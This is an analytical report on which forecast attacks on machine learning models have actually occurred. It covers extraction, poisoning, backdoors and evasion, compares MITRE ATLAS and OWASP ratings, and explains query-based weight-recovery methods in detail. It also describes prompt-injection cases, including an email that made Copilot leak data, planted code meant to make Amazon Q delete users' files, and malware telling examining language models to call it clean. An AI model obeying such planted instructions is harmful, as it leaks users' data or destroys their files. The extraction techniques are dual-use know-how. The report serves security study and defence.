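# Which Anticipated Attacks on Machine Learning Models Have Happened in Practice

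## The attack classes and the grades of evidence

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data. An attacker might copy a model without breaking into the computer it runs on, find out whose records it was trained on, corrupt what it learns, or disguise an input so that the model misclassifies it. Early results on fooling spam filters date from 2004, and the first known poisoning attack, on a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms, dates from 2006. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers posted on the subject to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

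The record of actual cases is tiny by comparison. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS held 33 case studies in September 2025, and researchers staged some of those. To find out which forecast attacks have happened, one has to know what kind of attack a report describes and how good the evidence for it is.

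### The parts of a model

To build a spam filter, for example, developers start with a few million emails that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. These emails are the training data. A training program goes through them repeatedly, and when the filter gets one wrong, the program slightly adjusts a large set of numbers inside the filter to bring its next verdict closer to the human one. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. After training, anyone who has the weights and the fairly short program that runs them has the model.

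Once in use, the filter receives emails that nobody has marked. Submitting an email is a query, and the filter's response is the output, which may be a verdict alone or a verdict with a confidence score such as 0.97. Chatbots are much larger and return text instead of a verdict, but they have the same parts.

Real systems are more complicated than this. Some filters keep training on each day's mail. Most companies that build on a large language model take another developer's model, which learned from text all over the web, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access by the query.

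These arrangements determine who can attack what. A stranger can send queries with an account, supply training data through a website that a developer's crawler visits, or supply an entire model by signing up to a model-sharing site.

### Where each attack acts

The attacks that need the least access work on a model's outputs. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries, then either uses algebra to recover its weights from the answers or trains a working copy on the queries and answers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists avoiding per-query fees as one motive.

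Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes an attack when the stronger model belongs to somebody else who has forbidden it, so whether a given case counts as an attack depends partly on a contract. Distillation also overlaps with extraction. In ATLAS, "Extract AI Model" means collecting a private model's answers and training a separate model on them, which is also distillation.

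Membership inference tries to judge from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This is possible because training reduces the model's errors on the records it uses, so the model tends to do slightly better on those than on other records. The simplest version of the attack classifies a record as a member if the model's error on it falls below a set threshold. Membership alone can reveal private information. If the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

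In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, or wrong about a few chosen cases while it otherwise performs normally. An attacker often controls the samples but not their labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but the service uses antivirus tools to determine whether to label it malicious. Vassilev and colleagues regard this restricted version as the realistic one for many systems.

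A model that somebody else has published can carry two separate dangers. A malicious model file is a downloadable model containing ordinary harmful code that runs when the file is loaded. Some formats for saving models can hold instructions as well as numbers, and MITRE names pickle, a common Python format, as unsafe for this reason. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model's weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. It needs no added code, so a file that holds only numbers can still contain one.

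People often confuse backdoors with malicious model files, partly because security companies also use "backdoor" for any program that lets an intruder into a computer. A headline about "backdoored models" may well be about malicious files. Backdoors also overlap with poisoning, since an attacker can plant one by adding examples that contain the trigger to someone else's training data. With any backdoor, the attacker has to act twice, first to plant the behaviour and then to present the trigger to the finished model.

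The remaining class is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a learned filter or classifier misclassifies it. The attacker does not change the model. The research literature has many examples of images with changes too faint for a person to see, but the definition also covers cruder methods, such as misspelling a tell-tale word in a spam message.

Some related attacks fall outside these classes. Vassilev and colleagues also cover prompt injection and jailbreaking, in which the attacker writes text that overrides a language model's instructions or safety restrictions. They leave out break-ins that resemble ordinary hacking, which they treat as a matter for conventional computer security. By that standard, a malicious model file is a doubtful example of an attack on machine learning, because the harmful part of the file plays no role in the learning. ATLAS still includes it,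 which is reasonable because the victim opens the file to get the model.

### Four grades of evidence

The phrase "real-world attack" covers too much to be useful. Vassilev and colleagues' section on real-world evasion includes both people who wore masks to fool an identity check and researchers who got past a commercial malware detector, though it notes that the researchers' work "did not result in attacks in the wild". Both happened, but they are evidence for different claims, so this report uses four grades of evidence to distinguish them.

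A laboratory result is an attack shown only on models or data that the researchers set up themselves. These experiments often give the attacker a lot of help. In a "white-box" experiment, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. This is a good way to test a defence against the worst case, but it is a poor guide to what an outsider could do. In a "black-box" experiment, the attacker can do little more than send queries, which is much closer to an outsider's position.

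In a demonstration, researchers or testers attack a real product or public service to show that the attack works. This tests the attack against a system as deployed, with its query limits and any other defences around the model, but doesn't establish whether anyone with something to gain would find it worth carrying out.

An observed attempt is a publicly documented act against a live system, where nobody has shown the act's effect on the model. A confirmed incident is an attack that someone carried out on a live system for their own ends, with public evidence of both the act and its effect. Those ends need not be financial, so an attack done as a prank or over a grudge also counts.

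A case's grade depends on who acted, whether the system was live and whether the attack had an effect. The actor is sometimes hard to identify, because researchers testing a public site can look just like criminals until they publish. What the attack would do is a useful clue, because a file that displays a harmless message when opened is probably a test, while one that steals passwords probably is not. A live system is one that real users or businesses depend on, so even a faithful replica does not count.

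Different classes of attack have different effects, and some are much easier to confirm than others. Evasion is visible immediately, for example when spam reaches an inbox. For a malicious file, the evidence is that its code ran on someone's machine. Poisoning is harder to confirm because the added data must change the model's behavior, and showing this strictly requires a comparison with a model trained without that data. The effect of distillation is inside another company's product, and membership inference changes only what the attacker knows.

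### Who vouches for a case

Most of these attacks leave no traces that an outsider can inspect, because the company under attack has the logs and the attacker has the copied model, if there is one. So the public usually relies on accounts from people with a stake in the matter.

Victims know the most about what reached their systems, but they choose what to publish and rarely see what the attacker ended up with. A company that accuses a rival of copying its model may be right, but it has a commercial reason to make the accusation and may withhold some of its evidence to avoid revealing how it detects copying. Security vendors are often the only people looking for attacks, so their reports shouldn't be dismissed. But they also sell protection against the attacks they report, which is a reason to check whether a report describes a crime or the vendor's own experiment.

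An entry in ATLAS does not remove the problem, because many of its cases come from outside MITRE. To argue that attacks on AI are real, MITRE (2023) cited losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, a case that ATLAS had received as a submission. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Fortinet, for helping to expand the catalogue. Some evidence never becomes public. MITRE (2024), for example, set up a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymized reports of AI incidents among themselves.

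A case's grade depends on the facts alleged, but whether to believe those facts depends partly on who reports them. A court finding, or an account from an investigator with no commercial interest, should count for more than a press release. When the only witness is an interested party, the claim should appear with that witness's name.

### The labels in ATLAS

ATLAS has had its own scale since September 2025, when MITRE added a maturity label to each technique in the catalogue. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system. Cunningham and Dotter say defenders can use a filter built on these labels to tell emerging threats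 from mature ones. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a label can change quickly.

The scale matches the four grades only loosely. Feasible roughly corresponds to laboratory results, Demonstrated to demonstrations, and Realized to the two grades above those. But maturity labels apply to techniques and grades apply to events, so one incident is enough to make a technique Realized even if every other known case of it is an experiment. The definition of Realized also requires only that somebody used the technique, not that the attack worked, so an observed attempt can get the same label as a confirmed incident. The definition of Demonstrated uses the word "realistic" rather than "real", so a red team that attacks a good replica of a company's system meets it, even though the grade for that work is laboratory result.

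The grades also depend on how finely ATLAS divides its techniques. A broad heading can be graded Realized while a technique under it, such as membership inference, is graded only Feasible.

The labels are still a useful check on how others describe attacks. Trend Micro, a security company, submitted its own finding to ATLAS and described the case as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack" against a model in the cloud. The model ran in a container, a standard package for moving software between machines. The closest technique in the catalogue is tampering with a store of such containers. MITRE labels that technique Demonstrated, which suggests it considered the case an exercise.

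### An invented case

If a university researcher builds a model file that runs hidden code and opens it on her own laptop, that is a laboratory result. It becomes a demonstration if she then uploads a harmless version to a popular model-sharing site to test the site's scanner, and the scanner lets it through.

A month later, a security firm finds a different file on the same site. It is disguised as a well-known speech-recognition model, the account that uploaded it is three days old, and its code would give a remote server control of the user's computer. The site deletes the file, which has no known downloads. A test is an unlikely explanation because the site is live and the code is plainly harmful. However, nobody has shown that the code ran on a victim's machine. This is an observed attempt, and the only report of it comes from a company that sells scanners. MITRE could already call the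 technique Realized based on this case, if publishing the file counts as using the technique.

The grade would be the same if the model had been downloaded 400 times, because automated scanners also download files and many people never open the models they download.

Then an animation studio announces that one of its employees loaded the file in the week before its removal. Investigators from outside the studio match the code to the scanner company's sample and trace stolen passwords to the same server. The act and its effect are now documented, and the evidence no longer comes from the scanner company alone, so this is a confirmed incident of a malicious model file. The speech model in the file may still transcribe well and have the same weights as the original. In that case, the theft is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a model's weights, even if every headline calls it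 a backdoor.

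## What was forecast and what the incident records show

### Gartner's 30%

Gartner, an American research and advisory company, predicted that through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. This early forecast was unusually specific, and its percentage and deadline should make it easy to check. It covers poisoning, extraction and evasion, since adversarial samples are the altered inputs that evasion relies on.

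Later writers turned Gartner's prediction into a much bolder claim. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), for instance, quotes Gartner as predicting 30% of "cyberattacks", without the word "AI". If criminals launched a million cyberattacks in a year and 100 of them were AI cyberattacks, Gartner's version would come true with 30 cases, while the misquoted one would need 300,000. The paper argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, so Apruzzese and colleagues had no reason to inflate the threat, and if anything the slip makes Gartner look more wrong than the original wording does.

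But the original can't be checked either, because nobody has counted all AI cyberattacks, and it isn't clear what to count. An "AI cyberattack" could be an attack on an AI system or an attack carried out with AI's help, such as a phishing email that a chatbot wrote. It is also unclear what counts as a single attack. One MITRE case study could count as one attack, three, or 16 million, because it involves three Chinese AI companies that, according to Anthropic, used about 16 million queries from 24,000 accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models.

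Spam makes Gartner's forecast even harder to assess, because spammers were disguising words to get past learned filters long before the forecast. If every such email contains an adversarial sample, the forecast may already have been true when Gartner made it. But if adversarial samples count only when an attacker computed them with an optimisation algorithm, there may have been hardly any.

ATLAS is a poor substitute for the missing count, because MITRE selected its case studies for involving AI in some interesting way. Six of those it marks as incidents date from 2020 to 2022, and four of the six concern evasion or poisoning. That is two-thirds, more than double Gartner's figure, but the share of such cases in the catalogue is very weak evidence of their share of attacks, so Gartner's forecast can be neither confirmed nor refuted.

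### Threat lists without numbers

Other early warnings listed possible attacks without predicting how often they would happen. In October 2020 MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became ATLAS. The matrix was based on very little real-world evidence. Seven of the case studies now in ATLAS have entry dates from that month, and MITRE marks five of them as exercises, its label for staged attacks and researchers' experiments.

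The other two are marked as incidents. In the first, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post abuse in 2016. In the second, an outside researcher found that anyone could register an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The researcher could reach passwords and stored video, and MITRE points out that somebody with access to the training data could have made the model misidentify people. Nobody is known to have done that, so Tay is the only founding case that was a hostile act against a model.

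In the same year, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies about attacks on machine learning. Most participants did not know how to respond, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, and poisoning worried them most. This is evidence of what companies feared, but it is easily mistaken for evidence of actual attacks.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published its first list of the top ten risks for language-model applications in 2023. Training data poisoning ranked third, and model theft was also on the list. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project that produced the list, later told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time.

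The 2025 edition dropped model theft, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. That edition ranked poisoning fourth, under the broader title of data and model poisoning. Poisoning has since fallen to fifth in the current edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August.

These moves are weak evidence about attacks. Poisoning fell in 2026 because another risk, excessive agency, rose from sixth place to third and pushed two entries down a place each. Excessive agency means giving a model so many tools and permissions that a wrong or manipulated output can do real damage. Model theft is still covered under an entry called unbounded consumption, which deals with users who make a model do far more work than its owner intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists model cloning among the possible results, along with huge bills and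 service failures.

Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's 2026 ranking. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to cost, since a cheap query can now set off a great deal of expensive computation, so the rise doesn't show that model theft is increasing. MITRE's ATLAS lists the cost threat as Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker deliberately runs up a victim's AI bill, but MITRE rates the technique and all three of its sub-techniques only Feasible, its lowest label. OWASP's ranking mostly reflects how much practitioners worry about a risk, which doesn't affect MITRE's labels.

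### What practitioners thought

Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several studies, done between 2020 and 2022, of how developers regard these attacks and whether they defend against them. Boenisch and colleagues (2021) heard from many developers who had "never thought about securing" their models. Sun and colleagues (2021) examined mobile apps that used machine learning and found that 41% did nothing to protect their models. Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners about defences, and the general response was "Why do so?" Bieringer and colleagues (2022) concluded from interviews that most developers didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a working system, though a third said they felt insecure about such attacks.

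Practitioners may have been indifferent because they had few attacks to deal with and sensibly spent their time on something else. An employee of Sophos, a security company, wrote in July 2022 that adversarial examples were not the company's primary concern, and its head of AI asked why it should prioritise them when plenty of more common attacks already got past detection. Sophos sees a lot of malware, so its judgement is informed. But the developers who had never thought about securing their models probably weren't looking for attacks on them, so the lack of reports from them is much weaker evidence that attacks were rare. The surveys included both kinds of respondent and didn't ask either to count attacks.

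The research literature was a poor guide to how often attacks happened, for a different reason. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% dealt with computer vision and 80% used standard benchmark data. A forecaster who read them would have learned much more about fooling image classifiers in a laboratory than about what criminals did to spam filters or fraud checks.

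### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Those numbers are strikingly low, but they depend partly on the words reporters chose. Tay, for example, has an entry in this database, and MITRE classifies it as a poisoning case, but a journalist writing about a chatbot that had turned racist overnight had little reason to use either search term. The search can also overcount, since a report can mention adversarial machine learning without describing an attack. The results are decent evidence that few people were reporting such attacks under their technical names, but they don't support much more than that.

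OWASP has since counted far more incidents. For its 2026 list, the team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort by risk. Wilson said this was the first time the project had enough data for incidents to influence its decisions. The incident data still determined only a quarter of each entry's score, and the practitioners' vote determined the rest, because the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

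A vulnerability database records flaws whether or not any criminal has used them, so the figure doesn't show that there have been thousands of attacks on AI. For example, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data without anyone opening the message. Microsoft gave the flaw a public vulnerability number and fixed it, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it in the wild. By the grades used for ATLAS cases above, EchoLeak is a demonstration, and a count that includes entries like it will be much larger than a count of attacks.

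Records of harm have the opposite problem, since many involve no attacker. Misinformation, meaning a model's confident false answers, ranked near the top of OWASP's incident data but near the bottom of the vote. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list. The gap may be the most useful result of the exercise for a company deciding where to spend money, but a model can make things up without being attacked.

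A separate public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries and maps them to both OWASP's risks and ATLAS. Its severity scale runs from "Critical" down to "Info", which is another reason to check what the entries are before citing the total.

### The ATLAS ratings in July 2026

ATLAS is much smaller, but MITRE rates each technique separately, so we can see which parts of the old forecasts are supported by real cases. The table gives the ratings from the July 2026 release. Where a technique belongs to a broader entry, the last column gives that entry and its rating.

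| Technique in ATLAS | What the attacker does | Rating | Broader entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | Gets a model to misjudge an input | Realized | None |
| Training Data Poisoning | Alters the data a model learns from | Realized | None |
| Extract AI Model | Trains a copy on a private model's answers | Realized | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (Realized) |
| Embed Malware | Hides ordinary harmful code in a model file | Realized | Manipulate AI Model (Realized) |
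| Manual Modification | Alters an input by hand, by trial and error | Realized | Craft Adversarial Data (Realized) |
| Poison AI Model | Changes a model's weights to change its behaviour | Demonstrated | Manipulate AI Model (Realized) |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Puts a trigger in an input to a backdoored model | Demonstrated | Craft Adversarial Data (Realized) |
| White-Box Optimization | Computes a deceptive input with full access to the model | Demonstrated | Craft Adversarial Data (Realized) |
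| Black-Box Optimization | Computes one by querying the model repeatedly | Demonstrated | Craft Adversarial Data (Realized) |
| Black-Box Transfer | Computes one on a similar model and tries it on the target | Demonstrated | Craft Adversarial Data (Realized) |
| Infer Training Data Membership | Judges whether a record was in the training data | Feasible | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (Realized) |
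| Invert AI Model | Reconstructs training data from confidence scores | Feasible | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (Realized) |

All three of Gartner's categories now have a technique rated Realized, but the last column shows that a broad label can mislead. Exfiltration via AI Inference API covers three ways to get private information out of a model by querying it. MITRE rates only one of them, Extract AI Model, as Realized. It rates the other two, which concern training data, as Feasible. A hospital worried about its patients' records might see the broad entry and wrongly conclude that criminals are already extracting training data this way.

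Manipulate AI Model is an even clearer case. Three of its four sub-techniques (changing the model's weights, its design and the instructions packaged with it) are only Demonstrated. The fourth, Embed Malware, covers model files that contain ordinary malicious code. It is therefore true by MITRE's labels that attackers have manipulated AI models in the wild, but most people would take that to mean one of the first three, which MITRE doesn't say have happened.

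The sub-techniques under Craft Adversarial Data show the same split between manual and mathematical methods. Manual Modification is the only one rated Realized. The three that use optimisation algorithms, which dominate the research literature, are all rated Demonstrated. This fits the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers mostly guess.

The purpose of an attack can also affect its label. MITRE describes Train Proxy via Replication in nearly the same words as Extract AI Model, but rates it only Demonstrated. A proxy is a copy that the attacker makes to prepare something else, such as finding inputs that will fool the original. Going by these two labels, real attackers have copied a model for its own value, but so far only researchers have copied one to practice on.

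Ratings can also be too low. MITRE rates Physical Countermeasures, which includes disguises, as only Demonstrated. But ATLAS includes the case of a man who wore wigs to get stolen identities past ID.me, an automated identity check, and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. MITRE links that case to the technique for evading a model but not to the one for disguises. A low rating may just mean that nobody has linked a known case to the technique.

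### Eighteen incidents and fifty exercises

The July 2026 release contains 68 case studies, of which MITRE marks 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises. MITRE has added 35 cases since September 2025, doubling the catalogue. Of these, 27 are exercises and eight are incidents, so the growth is better evidence of research activity than of criminal activity.

"Incident" is also a broad label. The 18 include the Clearview case, in which the person who got in was a researcher, and a case in which somebody slipped code into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The code was meant to make the assistant delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped it from running.

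Five of the 18 incidents concern evasion, more than any other attack class. Two concern poisoning, one concerns distillation and one concerns malicious model files. None concerns membership inference or a backdoor in a model's weights.

The remaining nine are mostly familiar kinds of computer crime that happened to involve AI. In two, the attackers used stolen logins to access paid AI services. In another, they took over computing clusters that companies had left open to the internet, and some of the machines ended up mining cryptocurrency. Three involve harmful code in software that developers install, including the Amazon Q case. Two involve malware that used a language-model service to write commands or to carry messages to and from its operators. The ninth is the Clearview case.

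The sample is small, and MITRE didn't collect it in a way that would justify percentages. Still, half of the incidents in its catalogue of attacks on AI fall outside all the classes the early forecasts covered.

### What the early lists left out

The biggest omission was prompt injection. Gartner's three categories don't cover it, and none of the case studies added to ATLAS in 2020 involves it. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, appears in those case studies, but only because researchers at Brown University rebuilt it before OpenAI released the full version.

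This gap is understandable because most of the models that worried people in 2020 classified images, files or emails, so they had no instructions for an attacker to override. ATLAS added its first prompt-injection case in March 2023. A user of MathGPT, a public website that answered maths questions with a language model, had got it to run code of his choosing and reveal the key the site used for its paid access to the model. He reported the problem to the site's developers, and MITRE classes the case as an exercise.

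OWASP's lists were published late enough to include prompt injection, which has ranked first in all three editions. About half of the 50 exercises in ATLAS now depend on hidden or hostile instructions, which researchers have planted in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages.

Only two of the 18 incidents involve planted instructions, and both attempts failed. One is the Amazon Q case. The other is a malware prototype containing an instruction for any language model examining the malware to report it as clean. Check Point, the security company that found the prototype, could not get the instruction to work on the models it tested.

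OWASP's much larger data set has the same gap. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection came first in the practitioners' vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers didn't try very often.

The way OWASP sorted its records may also have lowered the count for prompt injection. Prompt injection is a method of attack, and the harm it leads to may be leaked data or a deleted file. If the classifiers gave each record only one category, they could have filed some successful injections under sensitive information disclosure, which came second in the vote and ranked about as high in the incident data.

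## Recovering a model's weights through queries, and stealing the files

Model theft was one of the three attacks in Gartner's forecast. People first feared that a customer with an ordinary account could work out a model's weights from its answers. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces the mathematical problem to work by Baum in 1991.

Copying a model through queries became a commercial worry once companies began charging for predictions, because a customer with a copy no longer has to pay the fees. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe two other motives in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A spammer with a private copy of a filter can test messages against it as often as they like, and someone who wants the training data can search the copy for traces of it.

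### Recovering the weights or copying the behaviour

An attacker who doesn't need the weights can settle for a copy that gives the same answers on most inputs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures for such copies. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy gets right, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the original. If a spam filter misjudges 10 emails out of 100 and the copy judges all 100 correctly, the copy has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%. That copy would suit an attacker who wants a good spam filter, but not one who wants to know which spam gets past the original, because the copy doesn't reproduce the original's mistakes.

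An attacker's copy can have perfect fidelity on a test without having the original's weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* that many different sets of weights give identical answers. In a common kind of network, for example, doubling the bias and all the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every output unchanged. An attacker can therefore hope to recover at most an equivalent network, one that matches the original on every possible input. A copy that matches on a few thousand test inputs may still differ on others.

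### Solving for a linear model

School algebra is enough to recover the weights of the simplest models. A linear model multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more number, called the bias:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The model has d + 1 unknowns. Each exact answer gives the attacker one linear equation, so d + 1 independent answers determine the whole model.

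Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income and debt. An application with zero for both returns the bias. An application with an income of 1 and no debt returns the income weight plus the bias, and one with a debt of 1 and no income returns the debt weight plus the bias. Subtracting the bias gives the attacker both weights, so three queries recover all three unknowns. The answers have to be independent, because three applications with no debt would reveal nothing about the debt weight, however different their incomes. The attacker needs three queries whether the lender trained the model on a thousand loans or ten million.

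Many services return a probability p instead of a raw score. In logistic regression, a very common method, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so the attacker can recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of exactly 0.97 corresponds to a score of 3.48. If the service rounds to two decimal places, a reported 0.97 could come from any score between about 3.32 and 3.66, and the attacker needs more queries to narrow it down.

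Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's. They attacked the models through the public interface that any customer would use, but they had trained those models in their own accounts, so nobody lost anything. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

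BigML let its users charge others for predictions from decision trees, which sort an input by a series of questions, such as whether a loan is above a certain amount. Because a tree gives an attacker no equations to solve, Tramèr and colleagues changed one input value at a time and used the confidence score in each answer to recognise which branch they had reached. They recovered a credit-risk tree in 1,150 queries, so anyone who wanted more predictions than that would have saved money by copying the tree first.

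The researchers told the affected services in February 2016. Returning labels without confidence scores, the obvious defence, made the attack slower but did not stop it. Extracting a linear model had taken 41 queries on average and now took about 2,050, which would still have cost only around 20 cents at Amazon's rates.

### Why this does not carry over to large networks

A neural network computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to them, and feeds the results into further weighted sums. The best-known such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unknown weights of one layer end up multiplied by those of the next, so the attacker's equations are not linear and no simple formula solves them. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, they could only search for a good fit. After 11,125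 queries, their copy was very close but not exact, agreeing with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Cryptographers later found a way to recover weights from the points where a ReLU network's output changes slope. If an attacker moves an input gradually in one direction, the output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope. The attacker can use that change to work out the direction of the neuron's weights. Once they have the whole first layer, they can account for its effect and start on the second.

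Any error in recovering the early layers spoils the recovery of later ones. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), attacks of this kind could not get past the third hidden layer before the paper's improvements, and rounding errors are still the main obstacle to full extraction. Biswas and colleagues gave their attack many advantages, including access to the target's internal calculations, but their reconstructions of two networks that classify small photographs agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

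Language models are much harder targets still. The attacker has to submit words, and can't change a word by a tiny amount as they could a number. The models contain parts, such as attention, that the ReLU methods weren't designed to handle. They are also far larger than any model researchers had extracted, and their outputs have limited precision.

### One layer of a commercial language model

The last layer of a language model is an exception, because it is linear. The rest of the model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix to produce a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-4, for example, scores about 100,000 tokens, and h is far smaller than that.

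Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this mismatch in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns, where h is the model's width, so any list collected after h independent ones is a combination of those. An attacker can therefore find the width by counting the independent lists. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at 2,048. The same calculation also gives the last layer's weights, but multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

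Commercial services did not show customers the full list of token scores. OpenAI's showed the top five and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. This feature, called logit bias, has ordinary uses such as controlling a model's wording. Carlini and colleagues used it to move other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and pieced together the full list.

With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the layer would have cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version, but did not extract it, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked them not to publish the figures for gpt-3.5-turbo. Withholding the figures had little effect, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta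 (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated that model's width at about 4,096.

The attack worked on a product that millions of people used, and it was the first to extract exact information about the inside of a deployed language model. But it recovered only a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer and no obvious way to reach the one behind it.

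OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and showed a probability only for the token the model chose.

Ellis and colleagues could still estimate a model's width under those restrictions, and they used response times to estimate its depth and total size. In tests on 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models, while the size estimates for the larger models were off by about 53%. For models with billions of weights, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that costs over $200,000, a thousand times what Carlini and colleagues paid for the width of the cheaper version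 of gpt-3.5-turbo. The providers' changes seem to have worked rather well, since the method is this expensive and recovers none of the weights.

### The state of the art in December 2026

Researchers have since returned to small models and are working up to larger ones. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers the theory of recovering attention weights in a simplified setting. According to its impact statement, the work has no immediate implications.

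Language models consist of many similar blocks stacked on top of each other, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The largest step so far is *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 3, 2026), which recovered the working equivalent of one whole block with just over a million weights. The attack needed only 0.26 to 0.47 queries per weight, partly because each answer is a long list of numbers.

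This is still a laboratory result on synthetic blocks, under conditions that favour the attacker. Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the block's design, can feed it any numbers in place of words, and sees its raw output. A chatbot customer can do none of this. The copy's outputs were off by about two parts in a quadrillion when the block ran in 64-bit arithmetic, but by as much as 0.8% in one of the 16-bit formats that language models often use. Errors of that size would probably build up over dozens of blocks. Even if the lowest query rate held for a complete model with 100 billion weights, which nobody has shown, the attacker would need 26 billion queries.

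Researchers made all of these recoveries, and there appears to be no public case of a criminal or a competitor doing the same. None of the 18 incidents in ATLAS is such a case, and the Realized label for Extract AI Model refers only to trained copies.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence that attacks haven't happened for large models than for small ones. Nobody has published a method that would recover a commercial language model, so it would be surprising if criminals were secretly using such a method. But 41 queries could be enough to copy a small linear model and would look like normal use, so someone could have copied a lender's scoring model years ago without the lender finding out.

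### Leaked and stolen files

Copying the file is a far better way to get a large model's weights than recovering them through queries. The copy is exact in every layer, and the size of the model hardly matters.

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan the following month and spread quickly. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model, which was by then on a public model-sharing site. In both cases the leak probably came from someone with legitimate access to the weights, not from a break-in.

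In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI writing and images. Files including the weights of its new image generator were soon circulating online, and people could run the stolen model at home. Because the theft and its effect are both public, this counts as a confirmed incident, though the method was ordinary hacking.

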